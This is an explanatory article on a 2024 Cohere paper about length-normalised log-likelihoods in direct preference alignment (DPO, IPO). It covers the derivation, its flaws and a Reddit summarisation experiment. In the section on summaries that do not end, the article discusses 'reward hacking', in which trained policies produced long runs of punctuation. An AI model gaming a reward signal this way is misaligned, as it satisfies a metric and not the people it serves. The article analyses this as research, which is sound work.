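# Matthieu Geist and colleagues on averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment

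## Why the length of an answer affects preference training

*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, by Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, is a short paper about training language models on human preferences. Eleven researchers at Cohere, which develops language models, released it on 27 June 2024, with Matthieu Geist as corresponding author. They argue that when a model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, the training loss should divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length, as supervised training already does. When they tried this, they found a trade-off between the length of the model's answers and their scores. Geist is an applied mathematician and was an early member of Google Brain in France. He has since become a Principal Scientist at the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies machine learning to animal communication, according to its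 *Matthieu Geist* page.

### From preferences to a loss

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is the answer's log-likelihood, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to y.

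Every token probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each further token lowers the log-likelihood. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a 20-token answer has a log-likelihood of about −13.9 and an 80-token answer has one of about −55.5, only because it is longer.

Developers usually train a model in three stages. They first pre-train it on a huge body of text. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce example answers by raising the log-likelihood of those answers. The third stage uses preferences. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻.

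The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts by fitting a reward model R(x,y), typically on the assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) that a judge prefers y⁺ with probability σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so as to maximise the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

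R(x,y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The reference policy π_ref is normally the SFT model. The logarithm is the log-ratio, which is the answer's log-likelihood under the trained policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference policy. It penalizes the trained policy for drifting from the SFT model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure needs fresh answers from the model throughout training.

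Direct alignment methods avoid both the reward model and the fresh answers. They rely on the fact that the objective above has a known solution. For a given prompt, the objective equals a constant minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between π and the policy

π_R(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π_R is the best policy. The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

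R(x,y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

which expresses the reward through the policy. The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. A preference loss only ever uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pair and the two models:

h( β × (log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻) )

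The difference in the inner brackets is called the margin, and β times an answer's log-ratio is called its implicit reward. The loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) when h(z) = −ln σ(z) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) when h(z) = (1/2 − z)².

DPO's loss falls whenever the margin grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals 1/(2β) and rises beyond that point. *3D-Properties* (2024) writes IPO as the squared difference between the margin and 1/(2η), which is the same loss up to a constant factor, with η in place of β. IPO's fixed target is meant to prevent overfitting. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) recounts a toy example from the IPO paper in which DPO pushed the probability of the best of three options close to 1 at every strength of regularisation, while under IPO the outcome depended on that strength.

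In both losses, however, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

### One pair of answers

Suppose a preferred answer has 20 tokens and a rejected answer has 80, and that at some point in training every token in both has a log-ratio of 0.1. The trained policy then gives each token about 10.5% more probability than the reference policy does, so it has moved towards both answers equally per token.

The summed log-ratio is 2 for the preferred answer and 8 for the rejected one, so the margin is −6. Under standard DPO with β at 0.1, this margin implies that a judge would choose the preferred answer only 35% of the time. IPO's loss on the pair is 1.21, against 0.25 for a margin of zero. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens gives 0.1 for both answers. The margin is then zero and the implied probability 50%, as one would expect from a policy that has not yet learned to tell the two apart.

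Summing magnifies the policy's shift in either direction, in proportion to the number of tokens, so it doesn't always favor the longer answer. If every token's log-ratio is −0.1 instead, the sums become −2 and −8, the margin becomes +6, and DPO treats the pair as partly learned, again only because the answers differ in length.

The most important case for length bias (the tendency of preference training to produce longer answers whether or not they are better) is when the preferred answer is the longer one. If the preferred answer has 80 tokens and the rejected answer has 20, a uniform rise of 0.1 per token produces a margin of +6. The policy can therefore lower its loss without learning anything about what made the answer good. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained with the averaged form of DPO, justifies averaging on the grounds that when two answers differ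 in length, the gap between their summed rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. How often this happens depends on the preference data.

The reference policy removes some of the problem. Raw log-likelihoods differ widely between short and long answers from the start, as the figures of −13.9 and −55.5 show, but a log-ratio subtracts the reference policy's own log-likelihood. The two policies are identical when training begins, so every log-ratio is zero, whatever the length. Length starts to matter with the first update, because the summed loss pushes up each token of the preferred answer and pushes down each token of the rejected one with the same coefficient. The 80-token answer therefore receives four times as many pushes as the 20-token one. Averaging divides each push by the length of the answer, which makes the two totals comparable.

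### What supervised training averages

Grinsztajn and colleagues write that pre-training and SFT use a length-invariant loss, while RLHF and direct alignment do not. Their stated motive is to remove this discrepancy. That aim is reasonable, but the paper describes the supervised loss in two ways that are not equivalent.

Its formula for the SFT loss on a single answer is

−(1/|y|) × (sum over the tokens of ln π(y_t | x, y_<t))

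where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. This averages within the answer. A developer who uses it on a batch computes one average per answer and then takes the mean of those averages. The paper's text, on the other hand, appeals to the fact that batches are "typically averaged token-wise". In that procedure the developer adds up the losses of all the tokens in the batch and divides once, by the total number of tokens.

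If a batch has one answer of 10 tokens and one of 90, averaging within each answer gives each answer half of the total weight in the loss, so a token in the short answer weighs nine times as much as a token in the long one. Averaging over the whole batch gives every token the same weight, so the short answer gets a tenth of the total.

Both procedures can arguably be called length-invariant. Under the first, an answer's influence does not depend on its length. The second keeps each token's influence independent of the answer's length, so longer answers have more influence overall.

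The choice has drawn more attention in reinforcement learning, where the same two averages are available. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a batch in which a 5-token answer has a total loss of 14 and a 10-token answer a total loss of 19. Averaging per answer first gives a batch loss of 2.35, and averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2. More importantly, the first method gives each token of the short answer a larger gradient. The textbook warns that averaging per answer, although it seems natural when outcomes are what matters, can lead a model to overthink or can put too little weight on strategies that need more tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that averaging over all tokens lets long answers dominate the batch, and that a model trained this way can learn to ramble. These warnings concern reinforcement learning losses and do not automatically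 apply to DPO, but they suggest that neither average is neutral about length.

This is a problem for the consistency argument. The averaged loss that Geist and colleagues propose divides each answer's log-ratio by that answer's length, so it matches their formula but not token-wise averaging over a batch. Standard DPO is, if anything, closer to token-wise averaging, since it gives every token within a pair the same weight. A developer whose SFT code averages over all the tokens in a batch would therefore gain little consistency by switching to the averaged loss, and might lose some.

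Geist and colleagues also point out a limit to the comparison with SFT: the supervised loss is linear in the log-likelihood, and the preference losses are not. A different average in SFT only changes how much each example counts, but in DPO and IPO the margin passes through h, so length can also change which answer the loss treats as better, as it did with the 20-token and 80-token pair. This seems a stronger reason to worry about length than the mismatch with supervised training, and it holds whichever average the SFT code uses.

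### Averaging before there was a reason for it

Averaged log-likelihoods were already in use when the paper appeared. Grinsztajn and colleagues mention RRHF, an earlier method that trains a model to rank several answers by their likelihood. RRHF divided each answer's log-likelihood by its length, but its creators did not explain why.

Their other precedent is TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that many developers use for preference training. Version 0.7.5 added an IPO loss. Pull request 1265 later changed the IPO code to average the log-likelihoods instead of summing them, and version 0.7.11 included the correction. Geist and colleagues note that the IPO paper had not discussed averaging.

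The library's developers gave a practical reason for the change in the notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, where they wrote that they had fixed issues with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results" in their newest experiments. In March 2024, Argilla told readers who wanted IPO to use TRL's development version because of "a discrepancy", which it did not explain further. The only reason of principle is in the library's documentation. The 2025 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page states that "as per the paper" the IPO loss is averaged over the log-likelihoods of the answer, whereas the DPO loss is only summed.

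This is hard to reconcile with what the Cohere authors say about the IPO paper. They are well placed to know, since one of the eleven is Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, the IPO paper's first author. The restatement of the loss in *3D-Properties* also supports their account, because it uses the probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length. By August 2026 Hugging Face had removed the sentence, and the entry for IPO no longer mentioned averaging.

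The correction also changed the effect of β, because IPO aims at a fixed margin. When β is 0.1, that margin is 5. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the summed loss reaches it when the log-ratios differ by an average of 0.05 per token, while the averaged loss requires an average difference of 5 per token, a hundred times as much. Anyone who kept the same β after updating the library was in effect training with a far weaker tie to the reference policy.

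By early 2024, a widely used library summed log-likelihoods in its default preference loss but averaged them in another. Its documentation cited a paper as the reason for the difference, but that paper had not discussed it. Geist and colleagues at Cohere set out to derive the averaging using an "averaging operator", which replaces the probability of an answer with the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

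## The derivation and what it proves

The averaging operator, which Grinsztajn and colleagues write as F, turns any policy π into another policy:

Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x)

The numerator is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The geometric means of all possible answers do not add up to 1, so the operator divides by their sum, Z_F(x). On the log scale, F divides the log-likelihood by the length and subtracts log Z_F(x), which depends only on the prompt.

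Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with 2, 4 and 2 tokens, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.58, 0.76 and 0.58. Dividing these by their sum gives the probabilities under Fπ_ref, which are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. B gains because its four tokens must be more probable on average than the two tokens in A or C for the whole answer to reach the same 1/3.

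### From the operator to the loss

The second operator, T_R, is the standard RLHF solution with any policy π in the place of the reference policy, so that T_R π is proportional to π(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β). Ordinary RLHF and DPO aim at T_R π_ref. Grinsztajn and colleagues propose to aim instead at

π̃ = F⁻¹ T_R F π_ref

From right to left, the steps are to normalise the reference policy for length, find the best policy relative to that normalised reference, and then undo the normalisation. The paper calls the optimisation length-agnostic "in some sense", because T_R only acts on a length-normalised policy, and it calls the final solution length-aware.

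Nobody can carry out these steps on a real model, because each one involves a sum over every possible answer. But applying F to both sides gives Fπ = T_R F π_ref, or written out,

π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z₁ = [π_ref(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z₂] · [exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z₃]

where each Z is one of those sums. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x,y) = (β/|y|) ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

with Z = Z₂Z₃/Z₁. Compared with the standard derivation, only the factor 1/|y| is new. The last term cancels as before, which leaves the averaged loss:

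h( β × (log-ratio of y⁺ / |y⁺| − log-ratio of y⁻ / |y⁻|) )

This algebra is correct and holds for any choice of h, so it covers DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF's hinge loss. In code, the change adds two divisions.

The derivation also covers *SimPO* (2024), which has no reference policy. SimPO's loss averages each answer's log-likelihood and compares the averages directly, with a fixed margin. A reference policy that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens has an average log-likelihood of −ln V on every answer, regardless of length. This constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the averaged loss becomes SimPO's, apart from the margin. In the summed loss, the same reference policy would leave a term proportional to the difference in length between the answers.

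### The inverse and the infinite sum

Two steps need repair, though neither damages the loss.

The first error is in the formula for the inverse, which the paper gives as F⁻¹π ∝ π^|y|. If q = Fπ, then π = (Z·q)^|y|, where Z is a constant. The factor Z^|y| varies with the length of the answer, so it cannot be absorbed into an overall normalisation. In the three-answer example, F turned probabilities of 1/3 each into 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Applied to these, the printed formula returns 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44, while the exact one restores 1/3 each when Z is chosen so that the results add up to 1. For a finite set of answers, exactly one Z does this, so F is invertible, as the paper asserts. The error does not affect the loss, because the derivation of the loss uses Fπ = T_R F π_ref and never the formula for the inverse.

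The second problem is that Z_F(x) can be infinite. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens at every position, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of all its strings of a given length add up to 1. But if each string is scored by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the scores add up to 1.6 for strings of two tokens and to about 326 for strings of ten. The total roughly doubles with each further token, so the sum over all strings diverges if there is no limit on length.

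Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, raised a related point about DPO, whose normalising sum may not exist unless one bounds the length of answers or assumes that the reward decays with length. A ceiling on the reward would also make DPO's sum finite, since the reference probabilities add up to 1, but it would not help F, whose sum diverges even without the reward.

Real systems cap the length of an answer, so the sum is finite and the derivation is valid. But even with the cap, Fπ_ref puts most of its weight on strings near the maximum length, nearly all of them gibberish, because long strings vastly outnumber short ones and the geometric mean no longer makes them improbable.

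The policy π̃ is optimal in the sense that it maximises the average reward of answers drawn from Fπ, minus β times the divergence between Fπ and Fπ_ref. Users, however, receive answers drawn from π rather than Fπ.

### The policy that the averaged loss aims at

Grinsztajn and colleagues do not write out the policy that their composition produces, but the reward equation gives it directly:

π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (R(x,y)/β − c(x)) )

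Here c(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression is the ordinary RLHF solution for a different reward, |y| · (R − βc), which is the original reward minus a threshold, multiplied by the answer's length. Longer answers therefore gain more if their reward is above the threshold and lose more if it is below. Adding the same amount to every reward shifts the threshold equally, so the policy stays the same.

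Let A and B both have a reward of 1, let C have 0, and set β to 1. Then c is about 0.886.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reference policy | Standard optimum | Averaged optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A and B are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy. The standard solution gives them equal probability, while the averaged solution gives the longer one more. Using the printed inverse would give 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09, which would suggest that the method favours short answers. Averaging can also make a longer answer less likely. If C is the four-token answer and B has two tokens, C's probability drops to 0.01.

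An averaged loss therefore does not imply a length-neutral policy. The standard solution is more neutral by this measure, because its ratio π/π_ref depends on an answer's reward and not on its length. If the reward does not favor long answers, the standard optimum adds no preference for them. The length bias that people observe in DPO must then come from the preference data or from how training approaches the optimum.

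And training may not get close to it. The constant c(x) depends on every possible answer, but the loss compares only two, and the constant cancels out. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that this missing term explains a known fault of DPO and SimPO, in which the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability. In their illustration, a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three answers and trains on a single preference between the first two. Both can become less likely, while the third, which was not in the pair, becomes more likely.

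The summed loss stays the same when both log-ratios fall by the same total, while the averaged loss stays the same when they fall by the same amount per token. If both fall by 0.1 per token, a 20-token answer keeps 14% of its original probability and an 80-token answer keeps 0.03%, yet the averaged loss doesn't change.

### What each token receives

The gradient, which determines each training step, is

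β h′(z) × [ (1/|y⁺|) Σ ∇ ln π(y⁺_t) − (1/|y⁻|) Σ ∇ ln π(y⁻_t) ]

where z is the argument of h, the sums run over the tokens of each answer, and π(y_t) is short for the probability of token t given what precedes it. The factor h′(z) is the same for every token in the pair, so what distinguishes the tokens is the weight β/|y|, which replaces the uniform β of the summed loss.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) derive this gradient for DPO in *RainbowPO*. They argue that length normalisation restrains verbosity because the factor 1/|y| discounts longer sequences. This explanation fits when the longer answer is the preferred one, but when the longer answer is the rejected one, the same discount weakens the push against it. With 20 preferred tokens and 80 rejected ones, each rejected token gets a quarter of the push that each preferred token gets.

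Researchers have also worried about dividing by length in reinforcement learning, particularly in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to a prompt against their average and divides each answer's loss by its length. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), the division favors short correct answers, but it also lowers the penalty per token on long incorrect ones and so encourages the model to produce more of them. The paper also warns against taking the resulting longer outputs as a sign that the model is learning to reason. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier.

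The parallel is only partly useful because the position of the 1/|y| matters. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a loss that squares a residual for each answer, with the summed log-ratio inside the residual. It proves that multiplying each squared residual by a positive weight, such as one over the length, does not change the ideal policy. The weight only changes which errors a limited model is trained to reduce most. With one over the length as the weight, a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token answer with the same residual. The averaged loss instead divides the log-ratio itself, inside h, which changes the ideal policy.

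Length seems to have opposite effects on the gradient and the optimum. Tokens of a long bad answer receive a weaker push at each step, yet at the optimum that answer has less probability than a short one with the same reward. These results are compatible because a long answer needs a proportionally larger total log-ratio to reach a given average, and training builds up that total through many small updates. Which effect dominates in a real model depends on how long training runs and on how much one answer's tokens affect the probabilities of others. The derivation doesn't address either factor.

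### Setting β after averaging

When both answers have n tokens, the averaged margin is the summed margin divided by n. The averaged loss with coefficient nβ is then identical to the standard loss with coefficient β, for any h, so averaging only rescales β on such pairs. This gives a rough rule for choosing the new coefficient and explains why the values look so large. For example, the β of 5 used for *Limite 1B* is equivalent to 0.05 in standard DPO when both answers have 100 tokens. The averaged losses also worked best at higher values of β in the Cohere experiment.

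Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the identity to choose β for averaged log-likelihoods. They take the mean length of the two answers in each training pair, find the median over all pairs, and multiply it by the β they would use for standard DPO. For HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the median is 364.5 tokens, so a standard β of 0.05 becomes 18.225. For the older HelpSteer2, the median is 272 tokens and β becomes 13.6. They note that the two rewards match exactly only when both answers have the median length, and that otherwise the rule is "only a magnitude calibration, not an equivalent KL penalty".

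The averaged loss multiplies an answer's log-ratio by β/|y|, so a coefficient of 18.225 acts like a standard β of 0.18 on a 100-token answer and 0.018 on a 1,000-token answer. The constraint to the reference policy is therefore ten times weaker for the longer answer. This is the same length effect as in the three-answer example, and recalibration does not remove it. In that example, raising β from 1 to 2 matches the standard loss on two-token answers and brings A and B to 0.39 and 0.46.

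### Why divide by the length?

Grinsztajn and colleagues call their approach principled, believe they are the first to formalise averaging for direct alignment, and hope that their justification "will help make it a standard tool". The derivation does give averaging a consistent basis, because the averaged loss follows from the solution to a specific regularised problem. It does not show that this problem is a better one to solve than the original.

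The weak point is the choice of F. Every step from F to the loss would still work with some other positive function of length in place of the exponent 1/|y|. An exponent of 1/√|y|, for example, would give a loss that divides each log-ratio by the square root of the length, and an exponent of 1 gives standard DPO. The loss therefore inherits its normalisation from F through the composition F⁻¹ T_R F, so the choice of 1/|y| needs a separate justification. The paper's justification is consistency with supervised training, which depends on how a developer averages the supervised loss.

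Malladi offers a different argument, based on who labels the data. Language models that act as judges tend to favour long answers, and for some of them the reward grows linearly with length. If the judge's reward is |y| times an underlying quality r*, and the goal is to maximise r*, then setting r* equal to the policy's average log-likelihood gives a length-normalised loss without a reference policy. Malladi calls this derivation "hand-wavy" and admits working backwards from the result. Another problem is that solving the equation for the policy gives a log-likelihood of |y| · r*, which is the judge's length-biased reward.

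In *DPO Unchained*, the most general attempt, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuild DPO on a broad theory of human choice and ask whether its many variants still fit. To account for length, they look for the single number that best represents all the token probabilities of an answer under some measure of divergence. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that number is the geometric mean, which leads to averaging the log-likelihoods. This supports F without appealing to supervised training, but the number only summarizes each answer and, unlike Fπ, need not add up to 1 over all answers.

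But their framework also accepts other divergences, and under the Itakura-Saito divergence the best number is the harmonic mean. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.30 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The logarithm of the harmonic mean equals the answer's full log-likelihood plus a term proportional to its length. Zhou and colleagues identify this with an existing family of methods that correct DPO by adding or subtracting a length term instead of dividing by length. The theory therefore justifies two competing corrections, and choosing between them takes experiments.

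## The summarisation experiment

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested averaging on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. They trained four policies, using DPO, IPO and the averaged version of each, and compared the length and quality of the summaries. The posts come from the TL;DR dataset, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI prepared for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. One part matches posts with the posters' own summaries. The other contains pairs of summaries of the same post, with a human judgement of which is better.

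### One reward model with two jobs

The base model was Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The Cohere team first fine-tuned it on the human-written summaries. They used the resulting SFT model as the starting point for the four policies and for a reward model trained on the human verdicts. They trained each policy on the pairs for two epochs (passes through the data), or about 1,200 steps of 128 pairs.

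The experiment used the reward model to label the preferred summary in each training pair, in place of the human verdict, and to score the summaries that the policies wrote. Its labels matched the human verdict on 89.1% of the training pairs, so it must have reversed about one in nine. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is 72.1% in the body of the paper and 72.8% in the appendix, a difference too small to matter. Either figure is respectable, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

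Using the same reward model to label the data and judge the results makes the experiment a cleaner test of how well each loss trains a model to match a known preference. But the scores would not show a flaw shared by the labels and the judge, and one likely flaw is a bias toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The Cohere reward model was trained on the same dataset and may have the same bias.

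The team tried five values of β for each loss. They had each policy write 128 summaries every 100 steps and chose the β with the highest reward at the end of training.

| Loss | Values of β tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.1 |
| Averaged DPO | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Averaged IPO | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.3 |

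They then trained each policy again at its best β, this time scoring 1,024 summaries every 100 steps.

### Ten times or thirty times?

Grinsztajn and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the averaged losses do best at ten times the original β, but the values in their appendix give a ratio of thirty for both DPO and IPO.

A factor of thirty is probably right for the increase in β. On answers of equal length, averaging only rescales β, so the best β should be multiplied by roughly the number of tokens in a typical summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) measured these lengths while reproducing OpenAI's work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The median was 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones, although Llama2 splits text a little differently. Multiplying the best standard values by 31 gives 3.1 for DPO and 0.31 for IPO, and the nearest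 values on the grids are 3 and 0.3.

This agreement also means that the averaged loss worked almost exactly like the standard loss on a typical pair. Any difference must come from pairs with unequal or unusual lengths, from the small mismatch in β, or from chance. TL;DR has some pairs with such lengths, as the longest summaries in the preference data have 169 tokens. But Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length, so the dataset is an undemanding test of a method for handling it.

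### Higher rewards at the same length

In the main runs, the averaged policies' rewards rose more slowly than those of the standard policies, then overtook them before settling at a similar level. The averaged policies' summaries were shorter at first and longer by the end of the second epoch.

This reversal would fit the derivation if the weaker push on long answers dominates early in training and the extra probability the optimum gives to good long answers dominates later. The experiment does not test this explanation.

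The paper's main positive result comes from plotting reward against length. Each point shows one checkpoint of one policy, with its average reward and length over 1,024 summaries. The curves for policies trained with averaged log-likelihoods lie above those for the standard policies, so they earned more reward at the same length. Because the comparison is at equal length, a reward model that favours longer summaries is much less of a concern.

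However, the plot covers only the first 1.5 epochs, or about nine checkpoints per policy. The authors dropped the rest after seeing the summaries go wrong late in training. The averaged policies' summaries were also longest in the dropped part. Stopping early is normal practice, so the result could still be useful, but a developer would need a way to know when to stop before the summaries go wrong.

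The plot also mixes length with training time, because the averaged policies started with shorter summaries and their checkpoints at a given length probably come from later in training. Each loss appears at only one β, which the team chose by the reward at the end of training, when some outputs were already degenerate. Standard DPO with a higher β would stay closer to the SFT model and might also keep its summaries shorter for more of training. Plotting every β from the sweep would have shown whether averaging beats the best standard DPO result at each length.

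The paper reports no repeat runs. Huang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on the same task, trained every model with four random seeds. With their smallest model, two of the four runs drifted far from the SFT model, even though all four used the same settings. The judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the summaries from those two runs to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One run per loss therefore cannot show whether a moderate difference between two curves would appear again.

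Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may not capture the breadth of human preferences and that computing costs restricted their tests. They planned to try more tasks and more direct alignment methods. They also suspected that averaging would make the best β depend less on the dataset, which would be convenient for developers. They could not check this with only one dataset, and they state that the experiment provides no evidence for it.

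### Summaries that do not end

The late growth in length made the authors suspicious, so they read the summaries and found that some ended in long strings of punctuation. They call this reward hacking and report that it affected all four policies but was "more marked for averaging counterparts".

The printed examples only partly support that comparison. The appendix shows how each policy summarised two posts at four points in training, 32 summaries in all. At step 1,200, three of the four summaries from averaged policies end in stray symbols, such as a question mark followed by three asterisks, compared with one of the four from standard policies. But that one, from plain DPO, is by far the worst, with several lines of alternating question marks and exclamation marks. Both of plain IPO's summaries end normally. The authors presumably read many more summaries than they printed, but they give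 no count for any policy.

Five of the 16 example summaries from averaged policies do not fit the post above them, while all 16 from standard policies do. The first post is by a woman who hates losing arguments to her boyfriend, yet three of the averaged policies' summaries below it are about someone whose girlfriend of two years has suddenly left. At step 300, averaged IPO gives both posts the same summary, and averaged DPO's summary of the first post is nearly identical to it. Two policies trained with different losses are unlikely to invent the same break-up, so somebody probably copied summaries of another post into the appendix. A mix-up in the evaluation code would be more serious, because the reward model would have scored some summaries against the wrong posts, which could have made the averaged policies look worse early in training.

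The looser phrase "reward hacking or overfitting", which Grinsztajn and colleagues use in their discussion, fits the endless punctuation better than "reward hacking" alone. In RLHF, a policy hacks a reward model by trying out answers and learning from the ones that the reward model scores too highly. These policies learned from a fixed set of pairs and never received a reward for their own summaries. The paper also doesn't show that the punctuation raised the score, since its plot of reward over time stops before step 1,000 while the plot of length continues to step 1,200. Huang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained to give its score at the end-of-text token has no defined score for a text without one.

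Overtraining is the most likely cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the same dataset with the standard forms of DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Policies with a weak tie to the reference policy usually peaked within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The Cohere runs lasted eight times as long. IPO was less prone to the decline, which matches its clean endings in the printed examples. Adding a length correction to DPO did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4 had played no part in training the models it judged. The Cohere experiment had no such independent judge, so its reward might have kept rising after the quality of the summaries began to fall.

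Overtraining alone does not explain why the policies produced punctuation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links repetitive output to a "squeezing effect" in DPO. When training pushes down a rejected answer that the policy already considers improbable, most other answers also lose probability, which shifts to whatever the policy already favours. This is more likely when the answers come from another source, as they did here. OpenAI had collected the pairs years before Llama2 existed. A loop of question marks and exclamation marks fits this account well, but nobody has tested the account on these policies.

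A more mundane possible cause is how the code handles the end-of-text token. Many developers use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Huang and colleagues warn that, in that case, the training code ignores the token and the model never learns to stop. The Cohere paper does not describe how its code treats the token. But most of the printed summaries end properly, so the token's handling could at most have made a late failure worse.

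Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest regularisation as a remedy. Im and colleagues later added a term to averaged DPO that penalises any change in the combined length-normalised probability of the two answers. They found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in likelihood during DPO. In one Llama model, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. In a 30-token answer, one such token lowers the average by a third of a point, so averaging does not protect a policy from such outliers.

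### A second study from Cohere

In October 2024 Geist and four co-authors published *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of how direct alignment goes wrong. They asked whether a policy should keep the preferred answers as likely as possible. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The training data were 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and more than 100,000 of Cohere's own pairs. They tried six settings for each loss and trained for at most one epoch. The policies then answered 433 varied prompts, and a separate reward model compared their answers with those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

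The best policies usually had a moderate likelihood for the preferred answers and a moderate gap between preferred and rejected answers. Increasing either one did not reliably improve the results. Letting the likelihood drop slightly made the answers more varied and raised the win rate, while keeping it high helped the policies recall facts. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps led to worse results after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch of UltraFeedback.

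Shi and colleagues also identify two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the ten. In DPO and IPO, entropy typically rises at first, then often starts to fall at about the same time as the win rate. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which makes the output more random.

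A policy stuck on two punctuation marks looks like an extreme case of the first sign, and tracking entropy could have given the earlier experiment a stopping rule that did not depend on hindsight. But Grinsztajn and colleagues report no entropies, so the connection is a guess. The later study also provides little evidence about averaging. Shi and colleagues do not cite the June paper. They summed the log-likelihoods in both DPO and IPO and averaged them only in the hinge loss, "for better performance", without publishing the comparison. They found no significant correlation between the likelihood of the preferred answers and the length of the policies' own answers.

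The October study therefore makes it more plausible that the late failures are a general risk of direct alignment, but it doesn't explain why averaging would make them worse. The reason may be that averaging ties the policy less closely to the reference policy on long answers. Averaged DPO constrains a 150-token summary only a fifth as strongly as a 30-token one, so a policy that has begun to write long summaries is less constrained.

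## Later comparisons and use of the averaged loss

Grinsztajn and colleagues present their paper as the first to formalise averaging for direct alignment and the first to compare it with not averaging. The first claim may well be true, but the second is true only for losses with a reference policy, because *SimPO*, which appeared a month earlier, in May 2024, averages the reward and tests what happens without averaging. That test was most likely in *SimPO*'s first version, since it is in the main text and its authors dated the sections they added later.

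### SimPO with and without averaging

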